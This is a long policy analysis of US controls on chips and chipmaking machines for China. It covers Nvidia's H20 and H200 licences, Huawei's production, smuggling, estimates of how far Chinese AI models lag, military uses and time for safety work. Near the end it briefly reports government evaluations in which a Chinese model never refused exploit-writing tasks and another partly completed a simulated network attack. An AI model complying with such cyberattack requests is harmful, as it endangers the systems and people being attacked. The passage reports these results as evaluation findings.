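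The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants as few chip controls as possible. Its report *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break in the chip trade with China, which would go far beyond present controls. In the model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion of the lost sales, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain $62 billion. Most of the modeled losses therefore become sales for firms in allied countries, and those countries could limit this shift by adopting the same rules.

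The controls have had a clearer effect on where American companies make their machines. In 2021, the three big American makers sold China about 1.6 times as much equipment as the United States exported there. By 2024, the ratio had risen to 3.1, because the companies shipped more of their equipment from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen's industry sources attribute much of the shift to companies legally avoiding rules that applied only to exports from American soil. The United States loses manufacturing jobs as a result, even if the companies keep their revenue.

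### Studies of the affected companies

Economists have tested parts of the argument by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after a control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses in China. Three studies look at Chinese companies on the Entity List: *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025), and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines the American suppliers of restricted Chinese companies.

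| Study | Sample | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10,382 Chinese importers, 2000–2013 | Research spending +49%, patent applications +41%, sales −3%, capital −6% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List, 2006–2021 | Patent applications −10%, or −14% when adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |
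| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List, 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, jobs −33%, assets −36% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | 126 affected American suppliers, 2007–2022 | Revenue −9%, jobs −7%, no significant change in investment |

The 2007 rule provides the best evidence that controls increase Chinese efforts to become self-sufficient. The American government proposed to restrict 77 groups of products and then dropped 18 of them, so Liu and colleagues could compare companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 90%, and total imports of them fell by 55%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss.

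Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in related fields by 361%. The suppliers started from almost nothing, so this amounts to 0.07 more applications per supplier per year, or one for every 14 suppliers. The researchers also identified the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, so the sample may leave out suppliers that failed before then.

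There are other reasons for caution. The government dropped some products partly because other countries also sold them, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues match each affected company with a very similar one, the rise in patents remains statistically significant but the rise in research spending does not. At least until 2013, the companies did more research but sold slightly less.

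The two patent studies of the Entity List contradict each other. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had worked with American inventors, while companies without such partners filed more patents than before, so samples with different mixes of companies could give opposite results. Patent counts are also a poor measure of chipmaking ability, because a company can file many patents on an unreliable machine.

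The revenue losses in Albertson and colleagues' study grow from 35% in the first year after listing to 82% in the fifth. If the list mainly pushed companies to find better Chinese suppliers, their revenue would probably have recovered at least somewhat by then. But only companies listed before 2020 have five years of data. The study also covers just 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list, and it would miss any business that companies moved to new, unlisted affiliates.

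The average company in the study also had revenue of only about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, before it was put on the list. SMIC, which is on the list, now makes about 30 times as much in a single quarter. Beijing has much stronger reasons to protect SMIC than to protect a small supplier, so the average is weak evidence about the companies that matter most for AI chips.

Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers' shares lost 2.5% in the 20 days after a customer's listing, or about $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers to replace the Chinese ones. The restricted Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and also seem to have bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. These results support the claim that controls redirect business away from American companies. But the investment figure covers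 buildings and equipment, not research, and most of the data predate the October 2022 rules.

### Slower now, faster later?

Controls can make Chinese companies try harder and still reduce their output for many years. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls China's output of advanced chips would be 100 this year and grow by 20% a year, while with controls it would be only 40 but the extra effort would raise growth to 35%. Annual output with controls would overtake annual output without them in the ninth year, and cumulative output would do so in the twelfth. If the extra effort raised growth to only 25%, annual output would take more than 22 years to catch up.

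People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about the controls, with those who care about the next five years in favour and those who care about 2040 opposed. Rasser told The Cipher Brief that controls give the United States and its allies time, and that what they do with it matters. Critics such as Shivakumar and colleagues accept that China has lost access to advanced technology in the short run but doubt that the resulting advantage will last.

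Some of the evidence for short-run damage is weak. Shivakumar and colleagues note that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 following the controls, but the main rules came in October, too late to explain most of a full year's decline. An earlier CSIS assessment describes YMTC's reported layoffs of 10% of its workforce, which are more clearly linked to the loss of foreign equipment.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether China is merely slower now or will stay slower:

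| What to measure | If China is slower now but faster later | If China stays slower |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese machines for restricted steps | Progress speeds up compared with the years before the controls | Progress continues at the old pace or slows |
| Advanced chips made mostly with Chinese machines | Output and yield approach what foreign machines achieve | Output depends on old foreign machines and falls as they wear out |
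| Sales of Chinese machines abroad | Factories with a free choice start buying them | Nearly all sales remain in China |
| Purchases after a control is lifted | Factories keep their Chinese machines | Factories go back to foreign ones |

Market share inside China is less useful than any of these, because government quotas can raise it even if the machines are bad.

In lithography, there is no sign yet that the controls have put China ahead of its earlier plans. China missed its 2025 deadline for domestic immersion machines, though the controls may not have caused the delay, since Chinese targets are often too optimistic. The government also wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

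Chinese equipment makers sold almost nothing abroad in 2023, the latest year in Allen's figures. They supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide. Since China accounted for roughly a third of world purchases, almost all of their sales must have been at home. American Affairs argues that they are now formidable competitors in global markets, which newer export figures could confirm.

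Controls are most likely to have sped China up in etching and deposition, because Chinese toolmakers already had usable machines and mainly needed customers. For lithography, the best test will be SMIC's attempt to use Chinese immersion machines in production. If they print advanced wafers at a good yield well before 2030, the case that controls backfire will look much stronger. If SMIC uses them only for 28 nm chips and reserves its ASML machines for AI chips, China's extra effort will not yet have made up for the foreign equipment that controls blocked.

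## Selling finished chips to weaken Chinese chipmakers

Controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can make. Another proposal is to let Nvidia compete for those factories' customers. If Alibaba can fill a data centre with Nvidia chips, it has less reason to order from Huawei, and Huawei has less money for its next chip. Alibaba's programmers also keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so fewer people find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Over time, China would depend on American chips, and Washington could threaten to withhold them.

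### Who wants to sell what

Chips and the machines that make them can each be sold or withheld, which gives four possible policies. Khan proposed in 2021 to sell most chips and withhold the machines. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* took a similar position in 2025, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". McGuire would withhold both. So would Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it benefits if they are short of chips.

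| | Sell machines | Withhold machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell chips** | Broadly American policy before October 2022 | Khan, ITIF, and roughly the Trump administration since December 2025 |
| **Withhold chips** | No prominent supporter | McGuire, Amodei, and the Biden administration with many exceptions |

Hardly anyone argues for withholding chips while selling chipmaking machines, but American policy came close to that in April 2025. Washington blocked the best chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China, while Chinese factories could still buy many of the machines they needed. This is probably the best of the four combinations for Huawei.

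### The H20

The blocked chip was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of H20s in China in 2024 for $12–15 billion, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand rose further in January 2025, when DeepSeek released models that ran well on the H20. The Commerce Department responded in April by requiring a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

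In July 2025, the department reversed its decision and began issuing licences. By then, Beijing no longer wanted the H20, and Chinese officials told AI companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Nvidia stopped making the chip. Brookings writes that Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal, but Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing Nvidia's November filing, reports about $50 million in sales under the new licences, less than half a percent of the 2024 revenue.

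### Licences for 880,000 chips

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The rule that followed in January requires buyers to screen their own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that the rule limits China to half as many chips as American customers buy and bans military use. The US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, apparently through a tariff on the chips when they enter the country for testing.

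Many members of Congress objected. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that with free access to Nvidia's chips, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". In January, his committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, Roll Call (2026) reported.

BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China, granting the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips included H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Tencent got permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.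 This makes the condition on military use harder to trust, though it doesn't prove they would use the chips for military work, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. As of mid-May 2026, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s there. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but that "very few" chips had been shipped (Shepardson and Freifeld for Reuters). Nvidia put its H200 shipments to Chinese customers at less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. That revenue was $89.0 billion (Nvidia 2026), so the H200 sales came to less than $890 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is at most 36,000 chips, or about 4% of the number approved.

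Nobody had published a count of deliveries by early December. The House records released in November list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia assumes no revenue from data centre processors in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

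### Why Beijing refused

In its filings, Nvidia blames Chinese restrictions for the unsold H200s, on which it took a $0.4 billion charge. President Trump said China had not bought any "because they chose not to".

In December 2025, McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get Washington to approve a better chip. Washington then approved a much better one, and Beijing still kept nearly all of those chips out. Beijing could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a year of refusals during a severe chip shortage looks more like a policy than a bargaining tactic.

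According to Brookings, Beijing no longer trusts American suppliers. The United States allowed the H20, banned it after DeepSeek made good use of it, and allowed it again three months later. Chinese officials had to expect the same to happen with the H200.

Beijing also has a record of accepting worse service for years to build up a domestic industry. In the early 2000s, it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although their networks were better than China UnionPay's. It lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 but didn't license Mastercard until 2020, and Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in 2024. By then, UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. The comparison is imperfect, however, because UnionPay could expand as fast as shops and banks signed up, while Huawei can't make enough chips however many customers it has.

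Chinese officials may also care less than American ones about having the best AI models. In the Brookings account, the Chinese officials want good, cheap models used throughout the economy, and being a few months behind matters little for that. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would still rather have the chips.

### Whether sales would reduce Huawei's output

Competition from Nvidia lowers Huawei's output only if Huawei runs out of buyers before it runs out of parts. So far, parts have been the limit. Huawei is short of memory, other designers are waiting for wafers from SMIC, and prices have risen. When Nvidia's shipments to China fell in the first half of 2026, Huawei's rose by at most about half as much, so it seems Huawei could not fill the gap.

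The licence requests give a rough idea of how large the unmet demand is. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the 3.4 million chips would equal roughly 3.4 million H100s. Chinese designers will probably produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Suppose that Chinese companies wanted all the requested chips on top of everything Chinese designers could supply:

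| American chips delivered | China's new computing power, in H100-equivalents | Demand still unmet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |
| 880,000, as licensed | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 3.4 million, as requested | 4.5 million | None |

On these assumptions, Huawei would not lose a sale until China had four times as much new computing power as its own industry could provide. The requests probably exaggerate demand, since a company risks little by asking for too many chips. If companies asked for four times as many as they would have bought, the 880,000 licensed chips would have roughly met demand, and any further sales would have hurt Huawei. But those chips would still have given China almost as much computing power as its own industry did that year.

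McGuire similarly concluded that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than it could produce domestically in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even with high estimates of Huawei's production. The assumed three million is more than three times the number BIS had approved by May, but even the approved chips would have roughly matched the computing power of Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

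Nvidia could also hurt Huawei by forcing it to lower its prices. If competition had made Huawei charge a quarter less in 2026, it would have lost about $3 billion of its expected AI chip revenue, or about 40% of its estimated spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. The Chinese government could make up for that loss from its chip fund. Competition also didn't stop Huawei from buying that equipment in 2024, when Nvidia was freely selling the H20.

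### Dependence on Nvidia's software

The case for selling chips is stronger for software, because software habits don't depend on how many chips Huawei can make this year. A lab with 100,000 H200s would probably write its next model for CUDA even if it also owned Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese companies less reason to adapt their software to Chinese hardware. Beijing's refusal suggests its officials take this risk seriously.

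But the same refusal shows why the plan is hard to carry out. Beijing has more reason to block Nvidia's sales the more they would hold back Huawei. Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage, because a threat to cut off supplies works only if customers believe it, and those who do start looking for another supplier. The H20 ban had that effect after three months.

Chinese developers also use CUDA without new chip sales in China, because leading labs already own Nvidia chips or rent them abroad. However, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the United States moved in November to restrict such renting. Selling more H200s would prolong the use of CUDA, but probably by less than if Chinese labs had no other Nvidia chips. Switching away from CUDA is also getting easier as Huawei improves its software.

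### Nvidia's case and the lost market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would earn the money from the sales he recommends, has argued for years that export controls help Huawei. In 2025, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry". On 1 December 2026, he told House investigators that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to grow and set standards, as he says happened with 5G mobile networks. Two days later, he told the Senate that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

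Huawei has a partly protected market in China, but by 2026 much of that protection came from Beijing. Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies could not buy. The H20 ban helped bring about Beijing's protection, so Huang has a stronger case that the ban was a mistake than that new licences would end the protection.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar argument. It recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, so that China invests less in its own. It adds that Huawei's many phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa could give companies there a reason to choose its data centre chips too. McGuire argues that selling chips to China would instead help Huawei in those markets, because China has too few AI chips to build large data centres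 abroad, and using H200s at home would free Huawei's chips for export. McGuire's argument is more convincing for the next few years, because Huawei has too few chips to win many foreign customers.

Ten months later, *Ball game's over* concluded that the Chinese market was already lost and put the American share at "exactly zero". That is an exaggeration, since by IDC's count Nvidia still shipped slightly more chips in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026. Only a few of Nvidia's chips can have been H200s, so the rest may have been weaker models or older stock. The paper's prediction that American companies won't regain their former position is easier to defend, and Nvidia's forecast is consistent with it.

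Losing the Chinese market has not visibly limited what Nvidia can spend on research either. Nvidia reported that its data centre revenue rose by 110% to $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That is more than twice Huang's earlier estimate of the value of China's entire AI market.

### Megaspeed and the trouble with conditions

Selling only to approved buyers requires knowing where the chips end up. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly routing large numbers of restricted chips to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Investigators have not established that it did so.

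Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. If so, even a careful seller could have lacked information that officials had. But according to House Republicans, Huang could not say what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of failing to vet the H200 applications carefully.

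At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Smuggling undermines the policy of conditional sales, because China gets the computing power without Washington having a say over who buys the chips. It also shows that some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips badly enough to break the law for them, whatever Beijing prefers.

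Nvidia has promised to hire more compliance staff and to require some foreign data centres to use software that verifies where their chips are. The programme will cover more than 100,000 chips, which is under 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

The investigation has also made licensed sales harder to defend in Congress. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The ban that congressional leaders agreed on in early December covers Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which are newer than the H200. If Congress also banned the H200, it would mostly stop sales that Beijing already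 blocks.

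## What slowing Chinese production would gain and risk

People who disagree about selling H200s to China mostly agree that computing power matters. The case for hindering China's own chip production rests on that premise and two others:

1. Computing power limits how capable a country's AI can become.
2. The output of Chinese factories limits how much computing power China has.
3. A lead in AI is worth a good deal to the United States and its allies.

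### Computing power and its substitutes

AI developers need chips to train and run models and to test ideas for better models. The computing power used in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold per year since 2018, according to McGuire. He considers chips the only clear American advantage in AI and thinks China is equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

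*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, counters that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware, and that DeepSeek built highly competitive models by managing memory well and training on synthetic data (data that AI models generate). *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) adds that much of China's computing power sits unused. Castro is the president of ITIF, which opposes most chip controls.

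However, efficient methods help every lab that knows them. If DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the chips, an American lab with ten times as many chips can use it too and stay ahead. DeepSeek has also repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. Chinese labs could be short of chips even while other chips sit idle, if the idle ones are old or scattered among data centres too small for training.

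McGuire says DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was unsurprising. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast with Mallaby, McGuire cited private guesses that the effort had cost around $500 million, which a state-backed lab could afford. But staying six months behind gets more expensive as training runs grow.

Chips also determine how much a country can use its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The models didn't catch up, at least by Epoch AI's measure, but the United States still has the computing advantage. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies to write software or do research.

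### How long a shortage delays a lab

Suppose that the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, and that a Chinese lab has 1/r as much computing power as the American leader. To match the leader's present run, the Chinese lab's computing power has to grow by a factor of r. If it also grows by g each year, this takes

delay in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, a lab with half the leader's computing power is about six months behind (ln 2 / ln 4.2 = 0.48 years). A lab with 1/25 of the leader's computing power is 2.2 years behind (ln 25 / ln 4.2).

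| Gap in computing power | Delay at 2-fold yearly growth | At 4.2-fold growth | At 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 5-fold | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 25-fold | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |

Each halving of China's computing power adds six months of delay, so even severe shortages cause fairly moderate delays. When computing power grows faster, the delays are shorter, but AI probably also improves more each month.

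The formula assumes that both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, and that they use equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to their largest run. If Chinese computing power grew only threefold per year while the leader's grew 4.2-fold, China would fall almost three months further behind every year.

### Months behind instead of years

Huawei's expected output in 2026 is about 1/26 of Nvidia's. If Chinese labs had to work with that ratio, they would be expected to be more than two years behind, but every measurement shows a much smaller gap.

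Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, and Clark (2026) reported UK AISI's results in *Import AI 465*.

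| Source | Chinese models | Months behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4–7, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

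Some of the differences come from the method. Labs release models in steps, so a Chinese model often falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the better American one, the worse one or a smooth line through both. UK AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between an OpenAI model from August 2025 and an Anthropic model from November 2025, so this choice alone could change the result by three months.

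Gaps in percent are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) cited a Stanford report that put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap at about 3% in October. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known test of graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. Private tests are probably more informative, because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

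Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but still well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that required exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

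A seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in computing power under the formula. The gap in chip output is about 11 times larger than that. Part of the discrepancy arises because comparing Nvidia with Huawei exaggerates the gap between labs. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, most of whom don't train leading models, and Chinese labs still use Nvidia chips from earlier years.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that efficiency also helps, especially when a Chinese lab finds better methods first or can copy what worked elsewhere. A lab short of chips can also concentrate them on one large training run by running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers.

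Chinese labs also learn from American models through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Osmonbekov reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Its evidence deserves attention, but the committee wants tougher policies towards China, and nobody has measured how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

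Together, these advantages could easily account for the 11-fold difference. If imported and rented chips multiplied a Chinese lab's computing power by 2.5, concentrating that power doubled what its largest run received, and distillation and efficiency added another factor of 2.2, the total would be 11. These numbers are illustrative, and other combinations would fit equally well.

Some of the advantages may now be shrinking. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the US government and American AI companies were cracking down on methods that Chinese labs had long relied on. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

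### Chips from outside China

Limits on Chinese factories matter less if Chinese labs can get chips elsewhere. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips outside China. This was legal even in American-owned data centres when McGuire spoke to Mallaby, and McGuire said DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Mallaby called the loophole bigger than the part of the controls that Washington enforces.

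McGuire replied that renting at least left the chips where an American company could switch them off. But a cloud company can do that only if it knows who its customers are, and a Chinese lab can rent through a front company.

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It takes effect after 90 days and requires licences for chips sent to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Until 2027, no one will be able to tell how much renting the rule stops.

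China also gets AI chips through smuggling. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, cites a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that estimated that smuggled chips provided 10% of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and possibly as much as 40%.

The share of Chinese chips in China's supply determines how much production controls can achieve. Suppose new controls cut the output of Chinese factories in half:

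| Share of China's new computing power from its own factories | Fall in total new computing power | Added delay at 4.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 25% | 2.4 months |
| 25% | 12.5% | 1.1 months |

The table tends to overstate the controls' effect, because it assumes that Chinese companies don't replace any of the lost chips with foreign ones. Restricting machines while letting Chinese labs rent unlimited Nvidia chips would therefore achieve very little. The two kinds of restriction strengthen each other. The November rule makes Chinese labs rely more on Chinese factories, so controls on those factories would cause longer delays.

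Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese labs partly to a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026 alone. But McGuire thinks Chinese companies plan to spend so little mainly because they cannot buy enough chips. Huawei's higher prices and long queue of customers support McGuire's view, at least for the largest companies. Startups may have trouble paying for whatever chips are available.

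### What a lead of several months is worth

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now has doubts, and argues that a lead of three to six months doesn't matter much. Companies and armies take a long time to build AI into their work, so a country that does this quickly can get more from a slightly older model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese developers compete on things other than having the most advanced model.

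McGuire accepts that adoption matters but points out that if China had equally good models and also adopted them faster, the United States would be behind. McGuire thinks that if the US lead were 18 to 24 months, faster adoption in China could no longer make up for worse models. By the formula, a lead that long would require a 9- to 18-fold gap in effective computing power, while today's seven-month lead corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap. Production controls alone are very unlikely to widen the gap that much, which would also require far less distillation, renting and smuggling.

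A short lead could still be valuable if AI begins to speed up AI research, because the leader would improve faster and could pull away. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 but never catches up, even after stealing American secrets. The group argues in *Why America Wins* that "it all comes down to compute". This forecast depends on how much AI research needs chips as opposed to good ideas.

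The political argument for a US lead is that the country with the best AI will have the most influence over how the world uses it. *2028*, an essay attributed to Anthropic, warns that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and the argument depends on trusting the United States with the same power.

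A shortage of chips in China does little to stop Chinese models from spreading. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The House Homeland Security Committee found them in wide use across the American economy. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that they also run on American chips and cloud services abroad. A company in Brazil can run DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips even if Huawei makes few chips. Controls can weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but they cannot limit how many copies people run outside China.

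### Military use

The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, argues that export controls keep American technology away from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and raise its costs. The PLA wants AI. Bresnick's study of China's military ambitions draws on a CSET report that examined thousands of the PLA's public procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms, target-recognition systems, cyberattack tools and software that helps commanders make decisions. Bresnick suggests that decision software may appeal to the PLA because its officers have little experience.

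These uses need very different amounts of computing power. Bresnick thinks running large language models, combining data from many sensors and supporting commanders' decisions require advanced chips, while recognising objects in images often does not. Many of the PLA's requests were also for small sums.

The strongest reply to the military case is that an army needs only a small share of a country's chips. If the PLA wanted 50,000 H100-equivalents, it would need less than 5% of what Chinese designers will probably produce in 2026, or about 9% if controls halved production. Beijing could give the PLA priority, much as SMIC already does for Huawei, and leave civilian companies to bear the shortage. The PLA can also look for smuggled chips. Castro mentions a report of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military entities to get Nvidia chips.

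Controls could still affect the PLA by delaying the models it uses. DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the procurement documents, and the PLA would probably find it much harder to train a leading model itself than to run one. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next model by six months, the PLA also gets it six months later. The delay would matter most for tasks where a slightly better model makes a large difference, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. McGuire says cyberwarfare was one of the main risks the Biden administration had in mind when it introduced the controls.

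Bresnick concludes that controls would delay and hurt the PLA but not endanger its AI plans as a whole. That seems right for controls on finished chips, and controls on chip production work even more slowly. They are a poor way to keep AI out of Chinese drones, but they could more plausibly limit how good and how widespread the PLA's most demanding systems become.

### Time for safety work

Some researchers want the United States to stay far enough ahead of China that American labs could slow down or pause to make their models safer without falling behind.

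The current gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to how long the gap would last if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider such a slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If American models stopped improving, Chinese labs could catch up with them but would then have no stronger models to learn from. China's own computing power would matter more than it does now, which is one of the better arguments for production controls.

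Slower progress in China could also delay the spread of dangerous abilities. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, and the model never refused. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If such models arrived six months later, companies would have that much longer to repair their systems.

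But nothing forces American labs to use their lead for safety. They also compete with each other, so a lab that pauses may lose customers to an American rival even if every Chinese lab is years behind. A larger lead over China creates time for safety work only if the American labs agree to slow down together or the government makes them. Otherwise, the labs may use the time to build more powerful models sooner. Chinese labs that feel they are falling behind may also take more risks to catch up.

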